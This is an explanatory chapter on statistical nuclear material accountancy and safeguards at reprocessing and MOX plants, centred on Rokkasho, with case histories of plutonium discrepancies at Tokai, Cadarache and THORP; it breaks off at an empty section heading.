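The best-known estimate for Rokkasho comes from Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who published a paper in 1990, before the plant existed, asking whether IAEA safeguards on bulk-handling plants were effective. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that Miller calculated a figure of 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, assuming a 1 percent uncertainty and one physical inventory a year.

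Miller's 246 kg is about three times the 80 kg given above because it is 3.29 sigma, the smallest loss that the test detects reliably, while the 80 kg is sigma itself. Dividing 246 by 3.29 gives a sigma of 75 kg, which is 1 percent of about 7,500 kg of plutonium, so Miller used a throughput slightly below 8,000 kg. A throughput of 8,000 kg would give 263 kg.

The alarm threshold is 123 kg, and even an alarm doesn't give the probability of theft. So Lyman isn't quite right to interpret 246 kg, twice that threshold, as the amount that would have to be missing before anyone could be 95 percent certain of a diversion.

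Others reached similar figures. The Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* on a proposed US nuclear trade agreement with Japan quotes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's concern that 200 to 300 kg of plutonium a year could remain unaccounted for. The testimony also predicts that, over the life of the agreement, enough material for hundreds of bombs would be unaccounted for. These are reasonable estimates of how much could disappear without reliable detection, but they are not forecasts of how much would.

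The IAEA once built this limitation into its own standards. Its advisers had recommended in the 1970s that safeguards should detect the diversion of a significant quantity with a probability of 90 to 95 percent and a false alarm rate of no more than 5 percent. As large plants could not achieve this, the agency adopted a second standard, the *accountancy verification goal*, based on what measurements at a given plant could realistically detect. It calculated this amount as

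E = 3.29 × relative uncertainty × throughput

where E is the *expected accountancy capability*, the smallest loss that the accounts should reveal. For a small plant, E could be below 8 kg. For Rokkasho, it was Miller's 246 kg.

*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) objects that the agency had lowered its standard until existing safeguards could meet it. The formula supports this objection because it sets a more lenient goal for a larger plant. A plant passes if its measurements are as accurate as expected, even if a loss of enough material for 30 bombs could go undetected.

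The IAEA later dropped the accountancy verification goal but kept the 8 kg goal, so it no longer set a separate figure that showed the gap between the 8 kg goal and what accountancy could detect. Lyman found no mention of the dropped goal in the agency's 1991 inspection criteria or the 2001 edition of its glossary. Some people saw the change as an attempt to tighten standards. Lyman thought it could also be a way of hiding how poorly conventional accountancy performed. The published record doesn't settle the agency's motive, and the change had no effect on what the accounts could detect.

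### Does the plant have to meet the goal through its accounts?

The people who designed Rokkasho's safeguards accept the critics' arithmetic. Ehinger and Johnson, who both worked on international safeguards for reprocessing, write that experts always knew the available measurements could not statistically detect the diversion of a significant quantity at a commercial-scale plant. They disagree with the critics about whether this makes the safeguards inadequate.

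The defenders argue that the IAEA never intended the annual balance to detect diversion by itself. It added more frequent balances, cameras, seals and instruments that track solutions through the plant. A thief who takes 20 grams from every batch can hide the loss in the annual MUF, but still has to get the material out through a pipe, a sampling line or a door. Inspectors can look for signs of such a removal and check whether the plant is operating as declared. They have to do some of this anyway, because fuel that bypasses the input tank never enters the measured accounts and so doesn't affect MUF.

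International experts had doubts about the plan from the start. Johnson and Ehinger (2010), in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, recall that Rokkasho's planned throughput far exceeded anything the IAEA had dealt with, and that it had no model to copy. An early article in the IAEA's bulletin acknowledged that the agency had not yet developed definitive procedures for large reprocessing plants. From 1988 to 1992, more than 50 specialists from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA met in a forum called LASCAR to work out an approach. They recommended better accountancy and independent surveillance. According to Johnson and Ehinger, some of the recommendations proved more expensive and technically difficult than the forum had expected.

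Kuperman and colleagues accept that cameras and seals are useful but say they cannot replace accurate accounts. A reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks for inspectors to watch or seal them all. The critics also have a legal argument. Tom Shea, who chaired the PNNL panel, pointed out that every IAEA safeguards agreement makes material accountancy a fundamental measure. If so, it is odd that the accounts at the most sensitive kind of plant contribute so little to detecting a loss of 8 kg.

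However, the IAEA's stated objective allows detection by means other than accountancy. Jones (2020), *Can Bulk Nuclear Fuel Facilities Be Effectively Safeguarded?*, quotes the objective as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. A camera that records a theft would meet this objective as well as a material balance would. Jones, a critic, nevertheless concludes that plants of this kind should not be in states without nuclear weapons. The reasons include the measurement error and the possibility that a government could openly seize the plutonium and make weapons quickly, which better accounts would not prevent.

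The defenders' case is harder to evaluate numerically. The chance that cameras and flow instruments reveal a theft depends on the route the thief chooses, whether the thief has found a gap in the coverage, and whether an inspector recognises an unusual signal. These measures may well raise the probability of detection far above 6 percent, but no formula like the one for MUF shows whether it reaches 95 percent.

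The IAEA also relies on evidence from outside the plant. Under *integrated safeguards*, it can reduce some checks at declared plants once it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The rationale is that a state that diverted plutonium would still need a hidden workshop to turn it into a weapon, and inspectors might find that workshop. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that the IAEA can find every such site, and note that the material could go to another country. A terrorist group that obtained stolen plutonium might not need a facility in the same state.

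The critics drew different practical conclusions. Lyman argued that countries should forbid plants of this kind unless they can give highly credible assurance that inspectors would detect every significant diversion in time. Miller treated the detection goals as a fair test of whether safeguards work, partly because strict international accounts also lead national authorities to guard against insider theft. Miller also suggested ways to come closer to the goals, including measuring more accurately in the chemical process and in waste, and closing the balance every week instead of every year so that much less plutonium passes through the plant between tests.

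## Closing the balance more often: near-real-time accountancy

The weekly balance that Miller suggested in 1990 is a form of *near-real-time accountancy* (NRTA). The operator closes the material balance every few days or weeks while the plant runs, and the evaluator tests the results as a series. Each balance has a smaller error than an annual one, and a theft can trigger an alarm within weeks instead of at the end of the year.

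Annibal (1990), in *Statistical analysis and Kalman filtering applied to nuclear materials accountancy*, dates the first experiments with near-real-time accountancy (NRTA) at commercial reprocessing plants to 1980, at Tokai in Japan and Dounreay in Scotland. Plants using traditional accountancy at that time typically closed their balance twice a year. Tokai did not adopt NRTA for its inspections until 1991, according to Ehinger and Johnson.

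### A balance without stopping the plant

For a conventional stocktaking, the operator first empties the process as far as possible. Under NRTA the plutonium stays where it is, and the operator works around it:

1. Choose a cutoff time when as much of the plutonium as possible is in calibrated tanks.
2. Measure the level and density of the solution in each tank, and take the plutonium concentration from a sample or a process instrument.
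3. Estimate the plutonium in equipment that nobody can measure directly, such as pipes, pumps, evaporators and extraction columns.
4. Add up the receipts and shipments since the last cutoff and calculate MUF in the usual way.
5. Compare the new MUF, and the whole series so far, with the alarm thresholds.

The third step is the hardest. A pulsed column is a tall vessel used for chemical separation. Two liquids flow past each other inside it while pulses of pressure mix them, and the amount of metal it holds keeps changing. In *Statistical Near-Real-Time Accountancy Procedures Applied to AGNS Minirun Data Using PROSA*, Beedgen (1988) analysed a 1981 trial at the Barnwell plant in the United States, where the operator ran uranium through four such columns. The operator put the standard error of the columns' contents at 20 to 76 percent. Even using the lowest of these figures, Beedgen calculated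 a standard error of 8 kg of uranium for a five-hour balance, during which only 30 kg flowed through.

At Rokkasho, the operator built scale models of the extraction columns and the plutonium evaporator to work out formulas for estimating their contents. The plant's automatic sampling system cannot draw from many tanks at once, so inspectors could not take enough samples at a single monthly cutoff. The solution, according to Ehinger and Johnson, was to verify the inventory about every ten days, with fewer samples each time.

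### A year of weekly balances

Suppose that Rokkasho runs at full capacity for 50 weeks and processes 160 kg of plutonium in each. The throughput measurement has a standard error of 1 percent, or 1.6 kg, and each stocktaking has a standard error of 1 kg. Every balance includes an opening and a closing inventory, so

weekly σ = √(1.6² + 1² + 1²) = 2.1 kg

This is far below the 80 kg for the annual balance, but the evaluator now runs 50 tests a year, and any of them can give a false alarm. If each test has a 5 percent false alarm probability and the weekly errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year without diversion is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent.

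To get the annual figure back down to 5 percent, the evaluator has to allow only 0.1 percent a week. That corresponds to z = 3.09 and a threshold of 6.6 kg. If somebody takes 8 kg in a single week,

detection probability = Φ(8/2.135 − 3.09) = 74 percent

The annual balance had a 6 percent chance of detecting the same theft.

This improvement depends on measuring the inventory accurately. A group at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre studied a model plant that processes 10 tonnes of plutonium a year and holds 450 kg in process at any time. In *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material in a Sequence*, Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985) put the error of one such inventory at 2.1 kg. If the example uses 2.1 kg instead of 1 kg, the weekly sigma rises to 3.4 kg and the chance of detecting an abrupt loss of 8 kg drops to 23 percent.

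Closing the balance every day instead of every week could make things better or worse. The throughput error shrinks with the period but the inventory error doesn't, and five times as many tests require a higher z. With 250 daily balances of 32 kg and the same 5 percent annual false alarm probability, the results are:

| Error of each inventory | Weekly balances | Daily balances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 74% | 98% |
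| 2.1 kg | 23% | 19% |

All these figures are for an abrupt loss. A thief could instead take 160 g a week, which also adds up to 8 kg over the year. The weekly threshold of 6.6 kg is useless for detecting this, because a 160 g loss barely changes the chance that a week's balance will exceed it.

Adding up the 50 balances brings back the annual balance, since the inventories in between cancel. Its standard error depends on how the throughput errors of different weeks are related. If the 1 percent error is systematic and lasts all year, the total is uncertain by 80 kg. If every week has an independent error, the total is uncertain by only √(50 × 1.6² + 2) = 11.4 kg. With a 5 percent false alarm probability, the tests compare as follows:

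| How the 8 kg disappear | Weekly test | Annual total, systematic error | Annual total, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one week | 74% | 6% | 17% |
| 160 g every week | about 6% at most | 6% | 17% |

The 17 percent is hard to achieve because it requires weekly recalibration with no error common to all the calibrations. Avenhaus and colleagues made the same comparison for their model plant over 60 balances. The standard error of the total was 154 kg if nobody recalibrated the instruments, and 21 kg if the operator recalibrated all of them after every balance.

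### Testing the series

The weekly test treats each balance separately, so it misses the information in how the balances are related. They are related in two ways. First, neighbouring balances share an inventory. If the operator underestimates the stock at the end of week one, that week shows an apparent loss and week two an equal apparent gain. Second, a systematic error in measuring throughput pushes all the balances in the same direction.

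The simplest test on the series uses *cumulative MUF*, the running total introduced earlier:

C(k) = MUF(1) + MUF(2) + … + MUF(k)

The evaluator raises an alarm if C(k) exceeds a threshold that grows with k. The total reflects both abrupt and protracted losses, but its error also grows with k. In the example with independent weekly errors, the standard error of C(k) is √(2 + 2.56k) kg, which is 2.1 kg after one week and 11.4 kg after 50. The accumulated errors from earlier weeks can therefore hide a theft late in the year. *Present and Future Aspects of PROSA* (Beedgen, 1987) considers a model plant with a capacity of 500 tonnes of fuel a year. If somebody took 30 kg of plutonium in the last of 23 periods, the cumulative test would detect it only about 11 percent of the time.

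*Page's test* avoids this by forgetting periods in which nothing seemed to be missing. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and factories use it to notice when a production process drifts. It is often called the CUSUM test, for "cumulative sum". The evaluator calculates

S(k) = max[0, S(k − 1) + MUF(k) − K]

and raises an alarm if S(k) exceeds a limit H. K is an allowance subtracted from every balance, and S starts at zero and never falls below it. In the example, K = 1 kg and H = 11 kg would give a false alarm probability of roughly 5 percent for the year if the weekly balances were independent. Six weeks might look like this:

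| Week | MUF | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 kg | 0 |
| 2 | −2.0 kg | 0 |
| 3 | 4.0 kg | 3.0 kg |
| 4 | 3.5 kg | 5.5 kg |
| 5 | 5.0 kg | 9.5 kg |
| 6 | 4.0 kg | 12.5 kg |

None of these balances reaches the weekly threshold of 6.6 kg, but Page's test gives an alarm in week six. A small K suits slow losses and a large K suits abrupt ones, and Annibal says that running both versions side by side performs well overall. A mirrored version of the test checks for gains.

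A further group of tests first removes the connection between balances. The evaluator uses the earlier results to predict the next one, and tests only the difference between the result and the prediction:

R(k) = MUF(k) − expected value of MUF(k), given MUF(1) to MUF(k − 1)

These differences are the *MUF residuals*. They are independent of each other if the measurement errors are normally distributed and the evaluator knows how the errors are related. The expected value for the second week is MUF(1) times the covariance of the two balances, divided by the variance of the first.

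Suppose the first week showed an apparent loss of 5 kg. With independent throughput errors, the covariance in the example is −1 and the variance is 4.56. The evaluator then expects an apparent gain of 1.1 kg in week two, because the inventory measurement shared by the two weeks was probably too low. With a systematic throughput error, the covariance is 2.56 − 1 = 1.56, and the evaluator expects another apparent loss, of 1.7 kg, because the same measurement error probably persists in week two.

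Residuals are especially useful when the error is systematic. By the middle of the year, the evaluator has seen the same error in 25 balances and can predict its effect well. The standard error of the next residual is then about 1.1 kg, roughly half that of the raw balance, and a sudden loss of 8 kg would almost certainly trigger an alarm. The evaluator can also apply Page's test to the residuals to detect smaller losses that last several weeks.

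The best test depends on the kind of loss and on what the evaluator wants from the test. Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, compared several tests by the expected time until detection and by the chance of detecting an abrupt loss. Such comparisons are fair only if the tests produce false alarms equally often, which is easy to get wrong. Annibal discusses a comparison over 23 balances in which every test averaged 100 balances before its first false alarm. Cumulative MUF performed best, but it would have given a false alarm in 74 percent of campaigns of that length with no loss, against 21 percent for a test on residuals. Errors in cumulative MUF carry over from one balance to the next, so its false alarms don't occur at an even rate.

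### The limit that Avenhaus and Jaech found

In 1981 R. Avenhaus and J. L. Jaech proved that if a thief chooses the pattern of loss that is hardest to detect, no test on the separate balances is more likely to detect it by the end of the year than one test on the overall balance, which ignores the stocktakings in between. The result surprised people who had expected more frequent balances to make any theft easier to detect.

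Avenhaus and colleagues set out the argument as a game. The inspector chooses a test with a fixed false alarm probability. The thief wants a total amount M and chooses how to divide it among the n periods. The proof has three steps:

- If the inspector knew the thief's pattern, there would be one best test, given by a standard theorem of statistics called the Neyman-Pearson lemma. It adds up the balances after giving each a weight that depends on the pattern and on how the measurement errors are related.
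- The thief can choose a pattern for which all these weights are equal. The amount taken in each period has to be proportional to the covariance between that period's MUF and the total MUF. Against this pattern, the best possible test is the plain sum of the balances, which is the overall balance.
- The overall balance depends only on the total loss, so it has the same chance of detecting M however the thief divides it.

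An inspector who uses the overall balance can therefore guarantee the detection probability of the single-balance test, Φ(M/σ − z), and the thief can prevent any other test from doing better. In the worked example, the hardest pattern to detect is almost exactly 160 g a week, whether the throughput error is systematic or independent. The 6 and 17 percent in the table above are therefore practically the highest detection probabilities that any test with a 5 percent false alarm probability can guarantee.

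If an instrument at one plant overstates receipts by 160 g every week and a thief at another takes 160 g every week, the two plants' balances look the same. More frequent reports on a country's AI chips would have the same weakness if they all relied on the same wrong estimate of sales.

The size of the penalty for testing more often is clearest with only two periods. For two weekly balances at the Karlsruhe model plant, each with a standard error of 4 kg, the chances of detecting a total loss of 19.9 kg are:

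| Test | Half taken in each week | All taken in week two |
|---|---|---|
| Overall balance only | 95% | 95% |
| Cumulative MUF, tested after each week | 94% | 93% |
| Residuals, tested after each week | 88% | 99.9% |

Testing cumulative MUF twice lowers the probability of detection by one or two percentage points but gives the inspector a chance of an alarm a week earlier. Testing residuals lowers it further when the loss is split evenly, but is much better at detecting a sudden loss.

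### Is the worst case the right case?

Supporters of NRTA accept the proof but question whether the inspector should care only about the worst pattern. One of their replies is that the theorem is about maximising the chance of detecting a loss by the end of the year, so detection in March counts no more than detection in December. Since separated plutonium can become weapon parts within weeks, an alarm at the end of the year could come months too late. Annibal cites a comparison in which well-designed NRTA was only marginally worse than the conventional balance at detecting a protracted loss, and was likely to give the alarm much earlier.

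Another reply is that most thefts would not follow the worst pattern exactly, and small departures from it can matter a lot. Avenhaus and colleagues simulated 60 balances at their model plant, each covering five working days, with constant systematic errors. The table below shows the results for a total loss of 50 kg. The last column gives the detection probability for a hypothetical inspector who knew the pattern in advance.

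| When the 50 kg disappeared | Cumulative MUF | Page's test on residuals | Pattern known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts in all 60 periods | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| Equal amounts in periods 1–40 | 12% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Equal amounts in periods 11–50 | 7% | 96% | 99.9% |
| Two blocks of six periods | 6–9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Eight single periods, five apart | 6–9% | 95–99.9% | 99.9% |

The residual test almost never detected a thief who took the same amount in all 60 periods, but almost always detected one who stopped after 40. The test compares periods with each other, so without a theft-free period, the loss looks like a calibration error. When the thief stops, the balances change and reveal the loss. In the simulations with a loss in periods 1 to 40, the test usually gave no alarm until the theft was over, which limits its practical value. For the two blocks, in which the thief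 took about 4 kg per period, the alarm came on average two to five periods after the first loss.

These detection rates are probably too optimistic for a real plant. The simulated instruments kept the same systematic error for 300 working days, and the evaluator knew all the error variances. In a real plant, the balances will change if a calibration drifts or the operator replaces an instrument, and the evaluator has to decide whether the change came from the instruments or from a theft. The study also assumed that the operator's data were genuine.

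Based on these results, Avenhaus and colleagues recommended running two tests in parallel, one on cumulative MUF and one on residuals. The cumulative MUF test guarantees a minimum probability of detecting a loss spread evenly over time, and the residuals test is sensitive to nearly all other patterns of loss. If each test has a false alarm probability of 2.5 percent, the combined probability is at most 5 percent. They advised against running every available test at once because that would produce too many false alarms.

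The combination is a sensible compromise, but someone who steals slowly has roughly the same chance of escaping detection as before. At the model plant, the cumulative test had only a 90 percent chance of detecting even a 500 kg loss spread evenly over the 60 periods. NRTA makes it risky to steal a bomb's worth of plutonium quickly. To escape the statistical tests, a thief has to steal slowly and steadily, and so has to get material out of the building dozens of times.

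### Experience with plant data

Every test on a series of balances needs their variances and covariances, which have to come from estimates of the plant's measurement errors. Ehinger and Johnson recall that the lack of reliable error figures from the operator was a major problem for NRTA at Tokai.

A study of a real campaign at WAK, the small German reprocessing plant, shows how much the error estimates matter. Seifert (1990), in *Application of Near Real Time Accountancy to Nuclear Material Balance Data*, tested the same 20 balances twice, using a different estimate of the inventory error each time. The first estimate, a random error of 3.3 percent, came from the operator's repeated measurements of the same inventory during periods when nothing entered or left the plant. The second, a random error of 1.56 percent and a systematic error of 0.86 percent, came from published target values and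 average operating conditions.

None of the three tests gave an alarm with the larger error, but all three did with the smaller one, and one of them did so in every period except the first. Seifert thought the second estimate was too optimistic because it treated the plant's whole inventory as a single quantity and did not account for how the plutonium was distributed among the tanks. The first calculations with a more detailed model agreed with the balances.

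That explanation is plausible, but the method is risky for inspectors. Seifert points out that the tests can be used to check the assumed measurement errors as long as one can assume that nothing is missing, which an inspector can't. Increasing the estimated error until an alarm goes away could also explain away a real loss. The evidence for a larger error has to come from somewhere else, such as repeated measurements of the same inventory.

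A 1995 study compared eight sequential tests for Rokkasho before the plant existed. *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data* lists it as the work of Burr, Coulter and four others. The researchers used the planned process flows to calculate how much plutonium would be in each vessel, and how much would move, whenever the operator closed a balance. From these amounts and the expected measurement errors, they estimated the variances and covariances of the series of balances, then ran the eight tests on a variety of simulated losses.

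Later work on the plant gave little support for relying on statistics alone. *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring*, by Frey, Bakel and colleagues, concludes that even the most optimistic NRTA methods in use have a low probability of detecting a loss of 8 kg at a plant like Rokkasho. The probability is especially low in the first part of the plant, where the receipts are still based on the reactor operator's uncertain calculations. Ehinger, who helped describe Rokkasho's safeguards, was a co-author.

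This is consistent with the 74 percent in the worked example, which assumed an abrupt loss, an inventory known to within 1 kg and a measured input. If any one of these assumptions fails, the probability falls steeply.

### What Rokkasho added to the balance

Rokkasho's safeguards therefore include much more than the balance. Ehinger and Johnson count more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems. Inspectors can also visit and take samples at short notice, and look at selected operating records.

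**Solution monitoring** follows the liquid in the tanks continuously. Twelve of the most important tanks have precise pressure gauges for the inspectors, separate from the operator's, that measure volume to within 0.05 percent. Another 80 tanks have ordinary industrial sensors that send their signals to both the operator and the inspectors. Software checks whether each filling, emptying or mixing of a tank fits the normal pattern, and whether the volume leaving one tank matches the volume arriving in the next.

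A balance gives one figure for a whole area and period. Solution monitoring can show, for example, that 30 litres left a particular tank at three in the morning and did not arrive where they should have. This could expose a removal too small to stand out in MUF, or a leak like the one at the British plant THORP. It also helps resolve alarms that have an innocent cause. At WAK, inspectors copied readings by hand from the paper charts of 25 tanks, and several times used them to resolve a discrepancy or confirm the operator's account.

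The gauges measure level and density, not plutonium, so a thief who replaced a little of the solution with another liquid of similar density might escape notice. The readings can also be wrong. During commissioning at Rokkasho, the inspectors' side found that sheaths around the measuring tubes in the input tank trapped air bubbles and distorted the pressure readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, at great cost. Left in place, they could have caused a persistent error that the statistics cannot separate from a steady theft.

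**Unattended instruments** cover material that enters the balance late or only as an estimate. Cameras and radiation detectors follow each fuel assembly from the storage pond to the machine that cuts it up. Fuel diverted before it reaches the input tank doesn't affect MUF, but it would have to get past these detectors. Other instruments count neutrons from the leftover metal cladding and the canisters of solidified waste. These counts give only a rough estimate of the plutonium inside, but they provide a check on the operator's waste entries.

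In the section that turns the product into powder, 142 neutron detectors surround the gloveboxes. They estimate how much plutonium, including hold-up, is in each box while the process is running. They also record the movement of powder between balances.

The IAEA shares the on-site laboratory with the Japanese inspectorate. Before such laboratories existed, inspectors had to send small dried samples to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna. Inspectors can now get results of equal quality at the plant, soon enough to use in a balance that closes every ten days. The laboratory also gives them their own figures to compare with the operator's.

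That only works if the sample came from the right tank. The operator's system sends samples through pneumatic tubes at 20 metres a second, and the inspectors have their own sensors along the route. These record when each container passes and how long it takes, which makes it hard to divert a container and swap its contents on the way.

**Seals and cameras** preserve the result of a measurement. After a canister of product is weighed and its plutonium measured, it goes into a store monitored by two independent kinds of surveillance, such as cameras and neutron detectors at the entrances. As long as both show that nothing has left, inspectors can count the canister at its measured value without measuring it again. The material is now counted as items rather than measured in bulk, and the error in the measured stock stops growing. Cameras can also record events that no balance would reveal,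 such as someone carrying equipment into a place where it doesn't belong.

The system was expensive, and parts of it were harder to run than expected. Reviewing camera footage takes inspectors a lot of time even with improved software, and Ehinger and Johnson recommend using fewer cameras. Sharing instruments with the operator was supposed to save money, but the IAEA then had to protect the signals from tampering, and adding that protection afterwards raised the cost significantly. For future plants, Ehinger and Johnson recommend giving each party its own instruments wherever possible. They also warn against letting the operator see the inspectors' measurements before declaring its own, since it could adjust its declaration to match.

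*Development of Pattern Recognition Options for Combining Safeguards Subsystems* (Burr, Hamada and Skurikhin, 2012) describes work on combining process monitoring with the material balance and judging the two together by their detection probability. It defines this as the probability of an alarm given a particular diversion scenario, so someone must first specify how the material would be stolen. A high probability for one scenario does not show that the combined system would detect a theft carried out another way.

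## What large discrepancies turned out to be

Investigators tried, with varying success, to find the causes of four discrepancies in Japan, France and Britain, each involving between 39 and 206 kg of plutonium.

### 206 kilograms at the Tokai reprocessing plant

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the Tokai reprocessing plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977. The plant had extracted 6,890 kg, according to a news agency report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. The gap was therefore 2.9 percent of the expected total of about 7,100 kg.

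The government arrived at the 206 kg by comparing the plutonium that the plant had separated with the amount calculated to have formed in the fuel while it was in the reactors. The figure was not a yearly MUF. Kuperman and colleagues call it a shipper-receiver difference, but it also included plutonium that went into waste after the input tank.

A few months later, the science ministry published a breakdown, which The Japan Times reported:

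| Where the plutonium went | Amount |
|---|---|
| Highly radioactive liquid waste, some of it since solidified in glass | 106 kg |
| Radioactive decay | 29 kg |
| Cladding hulls, the metal tubes left over when the fuel dissolves | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |
| Total | 206 kg |

The investigation of the liquid waste began in 1996, years before the announcement, when the IAEA and Japan agreed to take random samples of waste that the plant had already sent to its storage tanks. By 1998 the samples had shown that the IAEA's measurements disagreed with the operator's declarations, according to the UN News article *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. While the plant was shut from 1997 to 2000, the IAEA, the Japanese authorities and the operator worked on better ways to prepare and analyse the samples.

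Lyman doubts that anyone could know the figures in the breakdown to the nearest kilogram, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in hulls and liquid waste. If the waste figure was uncertain by 10 percent, it could easily be wrong by 11 kg, more than a significant quantity. In January, the government had estimated that the liquid waste contained 94 kg, 12 kg less than in the later breakdown, although the later figure may have covered more of the waste.

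The remaining 59 kg is 0.8 percent of the expected total. The ministry pointed to the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium forms in a reactor. A persistent error of less than 1 percent in those estimates would be enough to explain the 59 kg. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because the plant has already dissolved the fuel and nobody can measure it now.

### Powder in the gloveboxes

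Tokai also had a plant that made *mixed-oxide fuel* (MOX), a mixture of plutonium oxide and uranium oxide. Staff at such plants handle the powder in gloveboxes, sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. Soon after the plant started in 1988, its operator, PNC, noticed that an unusual amount of plutonium was sticking to the equipment.

PNC and Los Alamos National Laboratory designed a system to measure this hold-up without opening the gloveboxes. Its overall uncertainty was about 15 percent, partly because of measurement biases. By 1994 the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kg. Even if all of it was hold-up, the system's measurement would have been uncertain by about 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out with 95 percent confidence that a significant quantity was missing.

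The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the gloveboxes, take out the powder and analyse it in a laboratory. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group that campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then agreed to shut down the plant and recover the plutonium. It spent about $100 million removing and cleaning the old gloveboxes and installing new ones. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg. So most of the missing plutonium had been in the equipment, but the remainder could still have exceeded one significant quantity.

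The same site had a related problem with scrap from decades of MOX research and production. Press reports in the mid-1990s said the scrap contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. Much of it also contained moisture or light elements, which give off extra neutrons when radiation from the plutonium hits them. These neutrons distort the measurements of instruments that estimate plutonium by counting neutrons. For heavily contaminated scrap, the error was between 10 and 50 percent, compared with the 4 percent the IAEA expected for scrap.

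A 10 percent error on 150 kg is 15 kg, and the smallest loss a test would reliably detect is 3.29 times that, or 49 kg. The IAEA wanted PNC to purify the scrap chemically so that a laboratory could measure it properly. The two sides formally agreed on a five-year programme only in 1998. In 2005, Lyman could find no public information about how it had turned out.

A French MOX plant at Cadarache had two separate discrepancies. In 2002 inspectors from Euratom, which runs the European Union's nuclear safeguards, found what they called an unacceptable amount of MUF. By September 2004 Euratom had accepted the explanation that inspectors and the operator had used different measurement techniques, and that old records described some materials poorly. Lyman asks why poor historical records would cause a problem only in 2002. Perhaps nobody had measured the old material carefully before then, but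 the published explanation doesn't cover this.

The second discrepancy came to light after the plant closed. The operator, Areva, had expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium stuck in the gloveboxes. In 2009 the French Atomic Energy Commission announced that the clean-up had already recovered 22 kg and that the total might reach 39 kg. The French nuclear safety authority ordered the work to stop that October. Kuperman and colleagues describe the underestimate as almost five significant quantities, but their figure counts the whole 39 kg. The difference from Areva's estimate was 31 kg, or just under four significant quantities.

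Finding more plutonium than expected is reassuring about the material found, which was still in the building, but it doesn't rule out an earlier theft. If the operator believed that the gloveboxes held 8 kg when they really held 39 kg, someone could have taken 20 kg before the clean-up, and the crew would still have found 19 kg, more than twice what they expected.

Lyman and Kuperman and colleagues give the MOX discrepancies in kilograms but not the plants' throughput, so it's unclear how the discrepancies compare with the 2.9 percent at the reprocessing plant.

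### The leak at THORP

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) operated at Sellafield in northwest England from 1994 to 2018. Its operator, originally British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), measured the dissolved fuel in two accountancy tanks. The tanks hung inside a sealed room from load cells above its ceiling, so the operator could weigh them with their contents.

Before taking a sample, the operator stirred the solution with pulses of air, which also made the tank swing. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006) explains that from 1996 the operator stirred for longer, and with partly filled tanks, to see whether this would make the plutonium measurements more accurate. The extra movement eventually broke a feed pipe through metal fatigue, which contributed to a real loss.

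The company's board of inquiry concluded that the leak began as early as July 2004 and became much worse on 15 January 2005. By the time staff found it on 20 April, 83 cubic metres of solution had collected on the floor of the room. The board estimated that the solution contained 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. The government regulator later put the amounts at 22 tonnes and about 160 kg, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. The board's plutonium figure is exactly 1 percent of its uranium figure, so the board may have used a rule of thumb. Either amount of plutonium is at least 20 significant quantities.

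The first clear warning came from the shipper-receiver difference. The broken pipe fed one of the accountancy tanks, so the lost solution never reached the scales, and the tanks seemed to receive less than the reactor operators had sent. Nuclear Engineering International gives these figures from the board's report for the three batches of customers' fuel, or campaigns, that the leak affected:

| Campaign | Dates | Difference | Date of the result |
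|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 July – 3 August 2004 | 0.59%, later 3.9% | about August 2004, then 13 April 2005 |
| B | 9 September 2004 – 29 January 2005 | 3% | 17 March 2005 |
| C | 31 January – 25 February 2005 | 9% | 14 April 2005 |

The normal range was 0.45 percent either way, so the 3 percent difference for campaign B was more than six times the allowance. An independent check confirmed it, but staff still thought the complicated calculation contained a mistake, and the plant kept running. Early figures for campaign C showed no significant loss, which seemed to support them. Operations managers didn't learn of the safeguards staff's concerns until all three campaigns had shown high differences. On 15 April someone requested an urgent camera inspection for that weekend, but operations managers didn't know the reason and postponed it.

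Other evidence had been available for months. A sample taken from the floor drain in August 2004 contained 50 grams of uranium per litre, and two more samples, in November and February, also contained uranium. Nobody acted on them. The level gauge in the drain had set off more than 100 alarms in eight months, and it still showed a normal level when the leak was found. The plant's control system had also recorded less solution arriving in the accountancy tank than had left the tank before it. Solution monitoring at Rokkasho makes this comparison, but THORP's operators did not routinely look at those records. Burrows and colleagues think the difference would have become noticeable only once the leak was large.

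Safeguards accounts were never meant to detect leaks. Livens and Bodel note in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that the calculations could take more than a month after a campaign ended, whereas the plant's safety case assumed that staff would discover a leak within days. The accountants deserve credit for finding the leak at all, since the instruments meant to detect it had failed.

The normal range was still too wide to reveal the loss of a single bomb's worth of plutonium, taken here as 8 kg. If the plant processed 3 tonnes of fuel on each day of campaign B, the low end of its usual rate, it handled about 430 tonnes, containing about 4.3 tonnes of plutonium. An allowance of 0.45 percent would then be about 19 kg, and a loss of 8 kg would have changed the shipper-receiver difference by only 0.2 percentage points.

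### Why near-real-time accountancy missed the leak

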